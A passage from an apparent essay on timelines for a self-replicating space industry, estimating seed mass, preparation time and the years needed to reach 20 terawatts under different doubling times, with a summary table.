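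The mass of the seed is uncertain. At the lunar model's 120 kilograms per kilowatt, it would be 2,400 tonnes, or 24 Starship payloads, not counting refueling flights. The self-copying factory in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* weighs only ten kilograms per kilowatt, which would make the seed 200 tonnes. However, Turyshev's panels, batteries and radiators alone would weigh nearly 600 tonnes at the seed's power, so 200 tonnes is implausible for a complete seed with present technology.

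Before growth could begin, engineers would have to develop and test the machines and get them to the site. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* considers pilot plants for space resources a credible goal for the next 10 to 20 years, and expects broad industrial self-renewal to take several decades more. AI that could do all the engineering might shorten this a great deal, so the table uses 5 and 15 years.

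The table is illustrative, not a forecast. It shows the years from the start of preparation until the industry reaches 20 terawatts, for three sizes of seed. The smallest seed has 64 kilowatts, the same as the first lunar landing in Metzger and colleagues' model, and needs 28 doublings. The largest has two gigawatts and needs 13.

| Doubling time | 64-kilowatt seed, 5 years of preparation | 20-megawatt seed, 5 years | 20-megawatt seed, 15 years | 2-gigawatt seed, 15 years |
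|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 14 | 12 | 22 | 19 |
| 1 year | 33 | 25 | 35 | 28 |
| 22 months | 57 | 42 | 52 | 39 |
| 3 years | 90 | 65 | 75 | 55 |

The doubling time affects the date most. For a 20-megawatt seed, a doubling time of three years instead of one delays the date by 40 years, while ten more years of preparation delay it by only ten. A seed 100 times as large needs six to seven fewer doublings, which shortens the timeline by about seven years if the industry doubles annually and 20 if it doubles every three years. But at 120 kilograms per kilowatt, that seed would weigh 240,000 tonnes and take more than two years to launch at three flights a day.

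Preparation time matters most when growth is very fast. If it doubles every four months, the 20-megawatt seed reaches the target less than seven years after it starts work, so a ten-year delay in getting it ready would more than double the total wait.
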